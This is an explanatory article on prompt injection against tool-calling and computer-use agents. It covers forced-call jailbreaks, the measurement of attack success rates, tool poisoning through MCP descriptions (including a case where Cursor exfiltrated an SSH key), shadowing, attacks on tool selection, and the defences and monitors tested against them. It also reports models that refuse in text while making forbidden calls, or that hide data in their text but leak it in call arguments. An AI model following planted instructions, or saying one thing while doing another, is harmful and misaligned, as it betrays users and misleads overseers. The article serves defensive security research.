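# Function-calling and visual prompt injection: how unchecked tool calls and screen reading let hostile instructions trigger actions

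## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot send an email or buy anything on its own. Developers give it that ability by connecting it to software that reads the model's output and carries out the actions it specifies. The combination is usually called an AI agent. Two kinds of connection are widely used. In function calling, also called tool calling, the model writes a structured request that names a function and gives its inputs, and a program runs the function. In computer use, the model receives a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard actions, which a program performs.

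Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text or an image where a model will read it, hoping that the model will treat it as an instruction. If the model can only produce text, the harm is limited to a bad answer, but when its output triggers actions, the attack can make a purchase, leak a file or run a command on the user's machine.

A harmless request can illustrate both connections. A user asks an agent to buy the cheapest glasses in an online shop.

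### Function calls

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers building on its GPT models, and Anthropic's *Define tools*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, describe the same basic four-step exchange.

1. The developer defines the functions. Each definition has a name, a tool description (plain-language text on what the function does and when to use it) and a list of arguments. For the errand there might be two functions, `search_products` and `place_order`.
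2. The model receives the definitions along with the user's request, and writes a call. Here it names `search_products` and fills in "glasses" and "lowest price first".
3. The developer's software runs the call.
4. The software sends the result, a list of glasses with prices, back to the model. The model then writes either a final answer or another call, in this case `place_order` with the product number of the cheapest pair.

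The third step, executing the call, happens outside the model. The API, the interface through which developers' software reaches the model, "will not actually execute any function calls", according to OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models*. The developer's program can therefore refuse a call, ask a person about it, or run everything that arrives. Both companies also offer a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the format in the definition, but a correctly formatted call can still order the wrong glasses.

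Outside text enters this exchange at two points. The more obvious one is the result in step four, because sellers and reviewers wrote the listings that the search returns. The other is the tool description. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions, and Anthropic builds a system prompt from them. This is harmless when the developer writes the descriptions, but many agents take their tools from outside servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools. A stranger's text can then appear beside the developer's own instructions. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", so models clearly rely on them heavily.

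Developers can also control whether the model calls anything at all:

| What the developer wants | OpenAI's setting | Anthropic's setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses whether to call a function (the default) | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call something, but picks which function | `required` | `any` |
| The model must call one named function | forced function | `tool` |
| The model may not call anything | `none` | `none` |

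OpenAI also lets developers restrict the model to a subset of its functions. The two middle rows are forced calls. Anthropic forces a call by starting the model's reply for it, so that the reply opens with a tool call. The model writes no explanation first and skips its thinking, the reasoning text it would otherwise produce before acting. This leaves it little room to decline, which at least one jailbreak experiment has exploited. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, now return an error when a developer tries to force a call. Claude Opus 5 still accepts forced calls.

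### Screenshots and clicks

A computer-use agent operates a whole computer, while a browser-use agent operates only a web browser. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides such an agent into perception, a planning "brain", and action. These parts run in a loop, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes for the Claude models.

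The application takes a screenshot of the shop and sends it to the model. The model decides what to do next, such as sorting the glasses by price. It then works out where the sort menu is on the screen, a step called visual grounding. It outputs an action with coordinates, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. In the next step, action parsing, the application translates that output into real mouse or keyboard input. OpenAI calls the code that does this an action handler. If the application shrank the screenshot before sending it, it must scale the coordinates back up, or the click will miss. The application then executes the click, takes a new screenshot, and starts the loop again. The errand might take several rounds to search, sort, open the first result, and buy.

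Screen control also works through function calling. Anthropic gives the model a fixed set of 17 functions for the screen, and Google has its Gemini model return a function call that represents a click or typing. These calls reveal less than a call to `place_order` with a product number, from which any observer can see what is about to happen. To know what a left click at (512, 742) will do, an observer needs the screenshot, since the same click could close a banner or confirm a payment.

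Newer designs also let a model do more in each turn. Anthropic lets a model return a batch of actions and warns that one batch can complete a multistep action in a single turn. A developer who wants a person to confirm important steps must therefore ask for confirmation before each action rather than once per reply. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI goes further and recommends letting the model write a script with loops and conditions to operate the interface. The application runs this script in an isolated environment.

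When a model reads the screen, every screenshot brings in outside content. With function calling, the developer decides which fields a search returns, but a screenshot contains whatever the page shows, including product photos, advertisements, reviews and pop-ups, all chosen by other people. An attacker might write readable words there or use an adversarial perturbation, which is a set of small pixel changes, computed by optimisation, that push a model towards a chosen output.

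Chen and colleagues list trouble recognising and locating interface elements among the weaknesses that agents have even without an attacker. A mistake in either step can make an agent click the wrong button even when its decision was sound. The page may also change after the model has looked at it, so OpenAI's sample code checks the control's location again just before clicking.

### The user as attacker and the user as victim

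In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The user tries to get the model to produce content or actions that its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping a request to buy glasses with a stolen card in a made-up story. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works for someone else. A seller might hide a line in a product listing telling shopping agents to choose that pair whatever it costs. (Chen and colleagues also speak of direct prompt injection, where the hostile commands sit in the user's own input. This overlaps heavily with jailbreaking.)

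The idea of the indirect attack dates from February 2023. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person prompting a model was the one trying to misuse it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that somebody else could attack by planting instructions in sources that an application was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. The routes they listed included web pages with text invisible to human visitors, emails, images, and snippets that a user copies and pastes without reading closely. Delivery through an image or a screenshot later became known as visual prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues also found that injected text could control whether and how the model called other APIs, and they likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary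 code.

Which defences make sense depends on whether the user is the attacker or the victim. Asking the user to confirm an action does nothing against a jailbreak, because the user wants the action. It can work well against an indirect injection if the user sees what is really happening, but often the user doesn't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public attack competition, notes that users tend to look only at an agent's final reply. Attacks in the competition therefore had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in that reply.

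### No dependable line between data and instructions

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and has largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the input, so the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no such fix. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as tokens (fragments of words) in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. Nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions and which are data. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate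 hides a sentence in their CV telling it to approve the application, the model may do so.

Developers can train models to give priority to real instructions, and can mark outside text as data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

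This argument is about what can be guaranteed, so it holds even if most injections fail. But training evidently does not stop them all. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection and still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands on web pages or in images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

David C recommends assuming that anyone who can inject text can use the agent's tools, and designing for that. He also recommends a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. The rule is attractive but restrictive. An agent that has read a seller's listing would have only the seller's privileges, which don't include spending the user's money. Taken literally, the rule would block the glasses errand unless something other than the model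 approved the purchase.

### Where a check can sit

Permissiveness and poor monitoring are separate properties of a system. A system is permissive if a call runs unless something stops it. It is poorly monitored if nothing independent of the acting model examines what the model reads, proposes or does. A shopping agent could place orders automatically while a separate program screens each one, which would make it permissive but monitored. Another agent might ask the user before each order, making it less permissive, but it would still be poorly monitored if the user saw only the model's own account of what it was buying.

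Prompt injection becomes dangerous when combined with tool calls that run without approval. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published daily in the first half of August 2025. Rehberger describes a recurring chain in which a prompt injection produces a confused deputy, which leads to automatic tool invocation. Allowing even a few commands to run without approval can be risky. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval of most commands, but its short list of pre-approved ones included network lookups that could carry private data out.

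A check can sit in five places.

- On the input, before the model reads it. Anthropic runs classifiers over screenshots and other tool results, and when they flag a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.
- Inside the model, through training to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted orders. This is the very component under attack.
- On the proposed call, after the model has written it and before anything runs. Google can attach a safety decision from an internal system to a proposed screen action. A person who approves a purchase also works at this point.
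- At execution, through limits on what can run at all. OpenAI advises an isolated browser or virtual machine, and a list of permitted sites and actions.
- Afterwards, through logs and checks of the actual outcome. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed calls may give early warning. A log cannot undo a payment, however.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences intervene before the model computes anything, while only a minority monitor what happens afterwards. David C would put more emphasis on fixed, non-AI limits on actions. An input filter has to recognise an attack by its wording, which the attacker can keep changing, whereas a ban on orders above a certain price holds however the attacker words the listing.

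### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly every study of these attacks reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the study's own definition of success. Shahriar and colleagues complain that the field has no other universally comparable metric. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that even attack success rates are not universally comparable. Its examples come from jailbreaking, but the same problems apply to these attacks.

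The number of tries is the largest of them. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for its rival, but it counted the best of 392 tries at each goal for the first method and a single output for the second. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% without a jailbreak by repeating unmodified requests 50 times each to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its replies more random.

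Goals differ as well. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model may answer without breaking any sensible rule. And the judge that decides what counts as a success, often another model, makes mistakes. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two systems both fall to half of all attacks. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the judge reports 60% for one system. With 76% and 16% it reports 46% for the other. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the systems are equally safe.

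*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying can have a much higher chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5% per attempt, that chance would be about 63% after 200 independent attempts. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent. People learn from failure, and some scenarios are harder than others.

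Comparing models within that competition is reasonable, because they faced the same kinds of task under the same definition of success. The competition's 0.5% can't reasonably be compared with an 80% from another study, because that study may have counted the best of many tries or dropped the requirement of concealment. It may also have counted a success as soon as the model wrote the hostile call, whether or not any software ran it, and attacks can lose much of their effect between those two steps.

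## A forced function call that leaves the model no way to refuse

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, July 2024) describes a jailbreak that got six language models to write harmful text inside the arguments of a function call. The jailbreak was weak on its own, but it nearly always worked when a single API setting forced the model to call the function. The attacker is a user with API access who writes both the message and the function definition. The function doesn't have to exist, because the attacker only wants to read the text in the call.

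The six models are long out of date, so the attack's success rates against them are only of historical interest. Researchers have since retested the attack on newer models and studied whether a model that has learned to refuse requests in text has also learned not to act on them.

### How the call removes the option to decline

In an ordinary chat, a model can refuse by writing an apology instead of an answer. When a function call is forced, the model has to reply with a call, so it can't reply with an apology instead. If the function's definition also marks an argument as required, the call has to contain a value for it.

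Suppose a developer defines a function for posting a review of some glasses, makes the review text a required argument, and forces the call. A model that knows nothing about the glasses can't reply that it doesn't know. It has to fill in the field, and the obvious way to do that is to make up a review. The attack put a request for harmful text, under a pretext, in the function definition, and the user's message contained little more than a request for the function.

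A model forced to call a function can still write a refusal in any argument that accepts free text, so Wu and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that it cannot refuse. But the forced call removes the usual place for a refusal, and the model may have had little training in refusing anywhere else.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the same kind of pressure with a harmless question. It showed models a social media post with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people were reacting. In prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with required fields, it invented one in all 40 trials. The type of field also mattered. In another test, on support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood every time, because that field allowed only a fixed list of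 moods. It never made up a quotation, and instead used the free-text field to write that no quote was available.

Some Claude models broke the format instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in prose in all 40 trials with the social media post, which was possible because Usman had requested the format without enforcing it. Usman also tested five open models with the format enforced during generation, which made refusing in prose impossible. These models invented an answer in 98% to 100% of trials.

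### The 2024 experiment

In 2023, others tried to jailbreak GPT-4 through function calling, using three different functions, and failed. According to Wu and colleagues, these attempts supplied the harmful request as an argument and looked for harmful text in the model's final reply. Wu and colleagues instead looked for it in the arguments that the model itself wrote.

They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The full collection contains many near-duplicates, so they took a subset that other researchers had already picked out. They sent each request to six models with the call forced, then used a version of GPT-4, which was also one of the six targets, to judge whether the result was a successful jailbreak.

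The results are reported as "1-shot" and "5-shot". Here, "5-shot" means that the attack made up to five attempts, each asking for a different type of text, and stopped at the first success. In machine learning, the term usually means that the prompt contains five worked examples. The table gives the success rates, along with two variations that Wu and colleagues ran on three of the models to find out why the attack worked.

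| Model | Forced call, one try | Forced call, up to five tries | Same text in chat | Model free to call or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 4% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% | – | – |

The average success rate is 85% with one try and 97% with up to five. With Gemini, 86% of the 50 requests succeeded within five tries, and the other seven failed every time. If every request had had a 58% chance on each try, about 99% would have succeeded within five.

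Wu and colleagues also ran three existing jailbreaks that disguise a request as code to complete. With five tries, the forced call succeeded more often than all three on every model. With one try, it succeeded less often on GPT-4o than two of them, which worked 92% and 90% of the time.

With an extra instruction, GPT-4o also repeated the harmful text from the arguments in its final reply for 96% of requests within five tries. Wu and colleagues then built the attack into a custom GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, and it worked for all 50 requests. A filter that checked only the arguments or only the final reply would have left the other route open.

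### Why the attack worked

Wu and colleagues suggest three causes. Developers may have given models less safety training on function arguments than on chat replies, users can force a function call, and providers did not filter the arguments.

To test whether models are less well trained to be safe in function arguments than in chat, Wu and colleagues pasted the function definition and the request into an ordinary chat. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 12% for GPT-4o, from 98% to 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 86% to 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the wording alone was not much of a jailbreak. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the training gap. But moving to chat both takes the harmful text out of the argument and leaves the model free to decline, and either change could explain the drop.

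When the model could choose whether to call the same function, the rates were 2% for GPT-4o, 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far below the rates with a forced call.

Comparing these rates with the chat results is more informative, because the model could decline in both settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% in chat to 34% with a function available, and Gemini's rose from 4% to 32%, which supports the training explanation for those two models. GPT-4o's rate fell from 12% to 2%, so forcing the call seems to explain nearly all of the effect for that model.

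The free-choice test doesn't separate refusing from not calling the function for other reasons, though. A model that is free to choose can refuse, but it can also ask what the function is for, answer in text, or call the function with something harmless. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models called the function. GPT-4o's 2% might therefore reflect firm refusals or a reluctance to call an odd function. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run a harmless version of the same task to see how often the model normally calls the function, and check what it writes when it doesn't.

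The Gemini API's safety filter for inputs and outputs blocked 34% and 30% of the requests in two of the code-based jailbreaks, but none in the forced-call attack. Wu and colleagues consider the lack of filtering a secondary cause of the attack's success, since a filter is separate from the model.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) independently tested forced calls a few months later. Its benchmark contains malicious tasks, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport, that take several steps with simulated tools. The tools had ordinary descriptions, so this was closer to a test of forcing by itself, and the effect was smaller. Forcing raised GPT-4o's harm score, which gives partial credit for the steps completed, from 48.4% to 57.7%.

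Forcing function calls doubled Claude 3 Opus's harm score, from 14.4% to 29.5%, but barely changed its refusal rate, which went from 85.2% to 84.5%, so the effect isn't visible from refusal rates alone. The published scores allow a rough estimate of where the increase came from. With forced calls, 15.5% of runs were not refusals, and their average harm score was 84.0%, which contributes about 13 points to the total. The other 16.5 points must come from runs that the judge counted as refusals, where the average harm score rose from about 4% to about 20%. Most likely, the model carried out a first step because it had to, and then refused.

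### Whether safety in text carries over to tool calls

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared agent tasks with similar requests that needed only a chat answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but 50.0% of the agent tasks. Two studies from 2026 examine this gap more closely, with models that were free to call tools or not.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, workplace roles with access to simulated records such as patient data. They used jailbreak prompts to ask for data that the models should not access, and counted a "gap" whenever a model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final text. Even when the system prompt told the models to check every call for authorisation, there were 219 gaps, and every model had some. GPT-5.2 did worst when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools. Of its 266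 refusals in text, 211 (79%) came with a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same condition was 7%.

The model writes its final text after the tools have returned their data, so it may have fetched the records, seen what they were, and only then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the forbidden query has already run by then. That is fair if the concern is access to the records, but the order of events still weakens the claim that the model refuses a request while carrying it out.

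Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoid this problem by looking at a single turn, before any tool has returned anything. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This evidence is limited to models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with a read-only tool.

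Nawal and colleagues also ran the two checks missing from the 2024 free-choice test. First, they asked for a harmless summary of the same page. The models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time, so a low rate on harmful requests didn't come from a general reluctance to use it. Second, they scored the answers whether or not the model had called the tool, and the results suggest that not calling it is a poor sign of refusal. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of harmful requests and gave harmful responses to 42.2%.

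The same ambiguity affects the comparison between models in *Mind the GAP*. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about them.

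This conclusion seems too strong. In most of the scenarios, any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden. A model that recognises a bad request and calls no tools therefore drops out of the comparison, and the remaining runs are almost bound to look unsafe. We can't tell from these numbers whether Claude's inaction was a refusal. DeepSeek V3.2 is a clearer case of tool avoidance. Encouraging it to use tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%. It is hard to see how that instruction could have improved its judgement, and the gain apparently came from making fewer calls of all kinds.

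Cartagena and Teixeira's main finding, stated as a general rule, is that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested transfer directly and found some. They trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls. The other four gave no clean result, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. With one training run per model, this is only pilot evidence, but it suggests that safety training in text can reduce harmful tool calls in some models, though not reliably.

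### Defences and later retests

Wu and colleagues discuss four defences, each with a drawback.

- Providers could stop users from forcing calls. Developers would then have to write more precise prompts to get the calls they need. Anthropic has already done this for several of its newest models.
- They could give function calls as much safety training as chat. This costs money and data, and might make ordinary calls less accurate.
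- They could filter the arguments. An attacker might get around this by asking for encoded text that the model can write and the filter can't read.
- They could add a defensive prompt, which needs no retraining and leaves users' permissions alone.

Wu and colleagues tested only the defensive prompt. It told the model to check that the function was safe before calling it and, if it was harmful, to put an apology in the argument, which gave the model a place to refuse. Adding the prompt to the end of the user's message cut the attack's success rate to 10% for the GPT-4 preview, 50% for GPT-4o, and zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding it to the end of the function description instead cut the rate to 10% for the GPT-4 preview and zero for the other three.

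These figures are impressive, but the attacker writes both the message and the function description, so only the provider could add the warning in a way that the attacker can't leave out. Wu and colleagues tested the warning against one fixed attack that didn't try to get around it, and they don't report how often it blocked harmless calls. They note that variants of their attack were already circulating online.

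More recent results on defensive prompts are mixed. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 attack on six commercial models with two other sets of harmful requests, SafeBench-Tiny (50 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). They then added a system prompt telling the model to look for hidden malicious intent in the whole exchange, including the tool definitions.

| Model | 2024 attack, SafeBench-Tiny | 2024 attack, JailbreakBench | SafeBench-Tiny with defensive prompt |
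|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 86% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 98% | 44% |

Two years later, the original attack still worked most of the time on four of these models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted it much better, though not completely. The judge and the requests differ from those used in 2024, so small differences from the earlier table are not meaningful. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues also introduced a successor that applies pressure over several turns of a tool-calling conversation and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests on average.

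The defensive prompt stopped the 2024 attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but barely affected it on GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max. Such a prompt relies on the model to recognise the attack, so it probably helps most with models that are already fairly resistant.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, found a similar spread among eight open models working as agents. They paused each agent shortly before a possible unauthorised action, then continued from that point twice, once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to consider safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action both times in 85.7% of cases. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0%, although the cases counted include those where it would have behaved well anyway. The safety reminder also disrupted harmless tasks. In 13.1% of harmless cases, Mistral-Small-24B finished the task after the neutral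 reminder but not after the safety one.

### What a monitor that reads arguments would have caught

In the 2024 attack, the harmful text appeared in the function's argument in plain language. GPT-4 judged which attempts had succeeded, so every reported success is a case it classified as harmful. A provider that had run the same judge on the arguments, with the same information, would have caught essentially all of these cases. Nobody measured how many harmless calls this check would also have blocked, and attackers would presumably have switched to encoded text.

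Such a monitor has to run on the provider's side and finish before the arguments leave the API, because the attacker controls the software that receives the call and only needs to read the text. Approval prompts and sandboxes in the application would not have helped, since the attack never needs to run the function.

When a model works as an agent for a company, the company's software can check each call before it runs, and it should not rely on the model's text to do so. A monitor that looked for written refusals would have passed all 211 of the GPT-5.2 cases above. Cartagena and Teixeira also describe runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive data with placeholders in its text but put the real values, such as social security numbers, in the arguments of its calls. They tried fixed rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With a neutral system prompt,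 these rules cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted about as many forbidden calls as before, which is unsurprising because they were given no information about the rules until a call failed.

A monitor can't always identify a harmful call from its arguments alone. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the harmful request and the harmless one led to the same call with the same web address, so a monitor would have needed to read the request too. Even then, it can easily mistake a sensitive topic for harmful intent. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal states to flag harmful calls, and at first it also flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests on the same topics, such as requests for fact-checking. After they added such requests to the training data, it caught at least 98% of harmful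 calls in six models, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A simple classifier that read only the text of the request did about as well. The requests all followed fixed templates, so real ones would probably be harder to classify.

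## Hostile instructions in tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, a third party hides instructions for the model in a tool description, which the user's agent loads along with the descriptions of legitimate tools. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in the forced-call jailbreak the user was the attacker and wrote the function definition.

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Invariant, an agent security company, made a tool that added two numbers and connected it to the coding agent Cursor through MCP. The tool also took a third argument for free text. Its description included instructions to read a file of credentials and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and to put both in the third argument. When asked to add two numbers, Cursor followed these instructions and sent the key to the server that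 ran the tool.

Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), who co-wrote the notification, says that most clients join the descriptions from all servers into one prompt, so one server's text can affect how the model uses another server's tools. Users rarely see these descriptions. Cursor asked for approval before the call, but its dialog showed a summary that left out the key.

A poisoned description can have three different effects on an agent that is shopping for glasses.

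- It can get a malicious tool chosen. The agent has several tools for searching shops, and the description persuades the model to use the attacker's.
- It can change how an honest tool is called. The description of a currency converter might add a rule that all orders go to a certain address, and the agent then calls the honest `place_order` with that address. Invariant calls this shadowing. In its test, Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else.
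- It can extract data through extra arguments, as the adding tool did. A search tool might ask for the user's card number, which it doesn't need.

With shadowing, the attacker's tool never has to run. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,348 test cases of this kind, built around 45 real MCP servers. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to perform the harmful action. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study recorded the calls they wrote rather than the consequences.

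### Three attacks on four small models

In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) tested three attacks and eight defences on the same 172 requests. For each request, the model had to choose the right function from several and fill in its arguments. The models also saw the source code of every tool, as they might in a company that hosts its own. The attacker wanted them to call an extra function with a bland name, whose code would try to delete a database table.

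- Direct prompt injection puts a fake administrator's order in the user's message. It leaves the tool descriptions alone, so it is useful as a comparison.
- Simple tool poisoning adds a similar order to every tool description.
- Renaming tool poisoning plants text in two places. The descriptions direct the model to a variable in each tool's code, and that variable contains a second order to call the malicious function.

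The table gives the success rate of each attack, followed in brackets by the share of requests that the model still handled correctly.

| Attack | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Granite 3.2 8B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (92%) | 0% (66%) | 0% (84%) | 0% (78%) |
| Direct prompt injection | 94% (6%) | 58% (20%) | 56% (34%) | 0% (80%) |
| Simple tool poisoning | 95% (4%) | 23% (50%) | 12% (72%) | 51% (39%) |
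| Renaming tool poisoning | 74% (24%) | 2% (69%) | 1% (84%) | 0% (83%) |

Granite 3.3 never followed the fake order when it came in the user's message but followed it half the time when it came in the tool descriptions. A model's resistance to one route is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another. The renaming attack worked only on Qwen3, possibly because that model gives more weight to the code.

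Simple tool poisoning assumes a strong attacker who can change every description in the list. Someone who runs one malicious server controls only that server's descriptions. But the planted text was crude, and nobody tuned it to the models.

### What the eight defences stopped

The first three defences in the table change the model's input. Watermarking checks the call, and the other four use a small "guardian" model to look for signs of an attack.

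| Defence | How it works | Effect on the two poisoning attacks | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description rewriting | A second model writes new descriptions from the tools' code | Stopped both on all four models | Didn't stop direct injection; Llama's normal accuracy fell from 66% to 55% |
| Tool obfuscation | Software replaces the names in the tools' code | Renaming fell from 74% to 35% on Qwen3; simple poisoning rose on Llama and Granite 3.2 | Llama's normal accuracy fell to 48% |
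| Cosine similarity | An embedding model picks the tool closest in meaning to the request | Renaming fell to 1% or less; simple poisoning fell to 21% on Qwen3 but rose to 99% on Granite 3.3 | Normal accuracy fell on all four models |
| Watermarking | Each approved tool's name carries a code made with a secret key | Flagged every malicious call before it ran | False alarms of 1–3% on three models and 50% on Llama |
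| Query jailbreak detector | Checks the user's message | Missed both | Caught all direct injections without false alarms |
| Tools jailbreak detector | Checks descriptions and code | Caught both every time | 22% false alarms |
| Query–answer consistency | Checks whether the call fits the request | Caught all successful renaming attacks but only 5–19% of successful simple poisoning | 11–13% false alarms |
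| Query–tools consistency | Checks whether the available tools fit the request | Caught 0–54% of successful attacks | 47% false alarms |

The last defence was useless against poisoning because it flagged a smaller share of poisoned cases (40% to 43%) than of clean ones (47%).

Description rewriting did best because it removed the attacker's text and restored accuracy. But it needs the tool's code, and an MCP server normally sends only names, descriptions and argument formats, so the defence suits internal and open-source tools better than remote ones. An attacker could also try to mislead the rewriting model through the code, though nobody tested this directly.

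Watermarking left the models about as easy to fool as before. Qwen3 still attempted the malicious call in 95% of simple poisoning cases, but the software could detect that the function's name lacked a valid code. Llama often failed to copy the codes exactly, which explains its false alarms. A plain list of approved tool names would have caught the same malicious calls without requiring the model to copy anything. Neither method would catch a call to an approved email tool that uses the attacker's address.

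The attack had put its instruction in every tool description, so whichever tool the embedding model picked probably still carried it. This may explain the cosine similarity result, which is surprising because choosing a tool by its meaning should exclude the malicious function.

Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers everything and that the defences aren't ready for real use. In their data, description rewriting combined with the query jailbreak detector would have stopped all three attacks. However, they didn't test that pair, and the attacks weren't designed to get around any defence.

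### Getting a malicious tool chosen

An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description for each request, so it usually chooses in two stages. A retriever first picks a few candidates whose descriptions resemble the request, and the model then picks one. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a gift under $80 rated at least 4.5 stars. The retriever returns three tools, for gift ideas, product comparison and product search, and the model picks product search.

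Shi and colleagues, who presented their work at the NDSS security symposium, attack both stages with a single description. The chance that the agent picks the malicious tool is

P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved),

so the attack fails if either factor is close to zero. A bare order to pick the tool may sway the model, but it has little in common with a request for a gift, so the retriever tends to leave it out. An ordinary description of a gift finder gets through retrieval but then has to compete with honest tools that do the same job.

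The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one that resembles the requests users are likely to make and one that influences the model's choice. The attacker knows the kind of task but can't see the agent's tools, retriever or model, or the user's exact words, so Shi and colleagues tuned the text on stand-ins for all of these. In one version of the attack, a language model repeatedly revises the text. The other version calculates which wording changes would help most.

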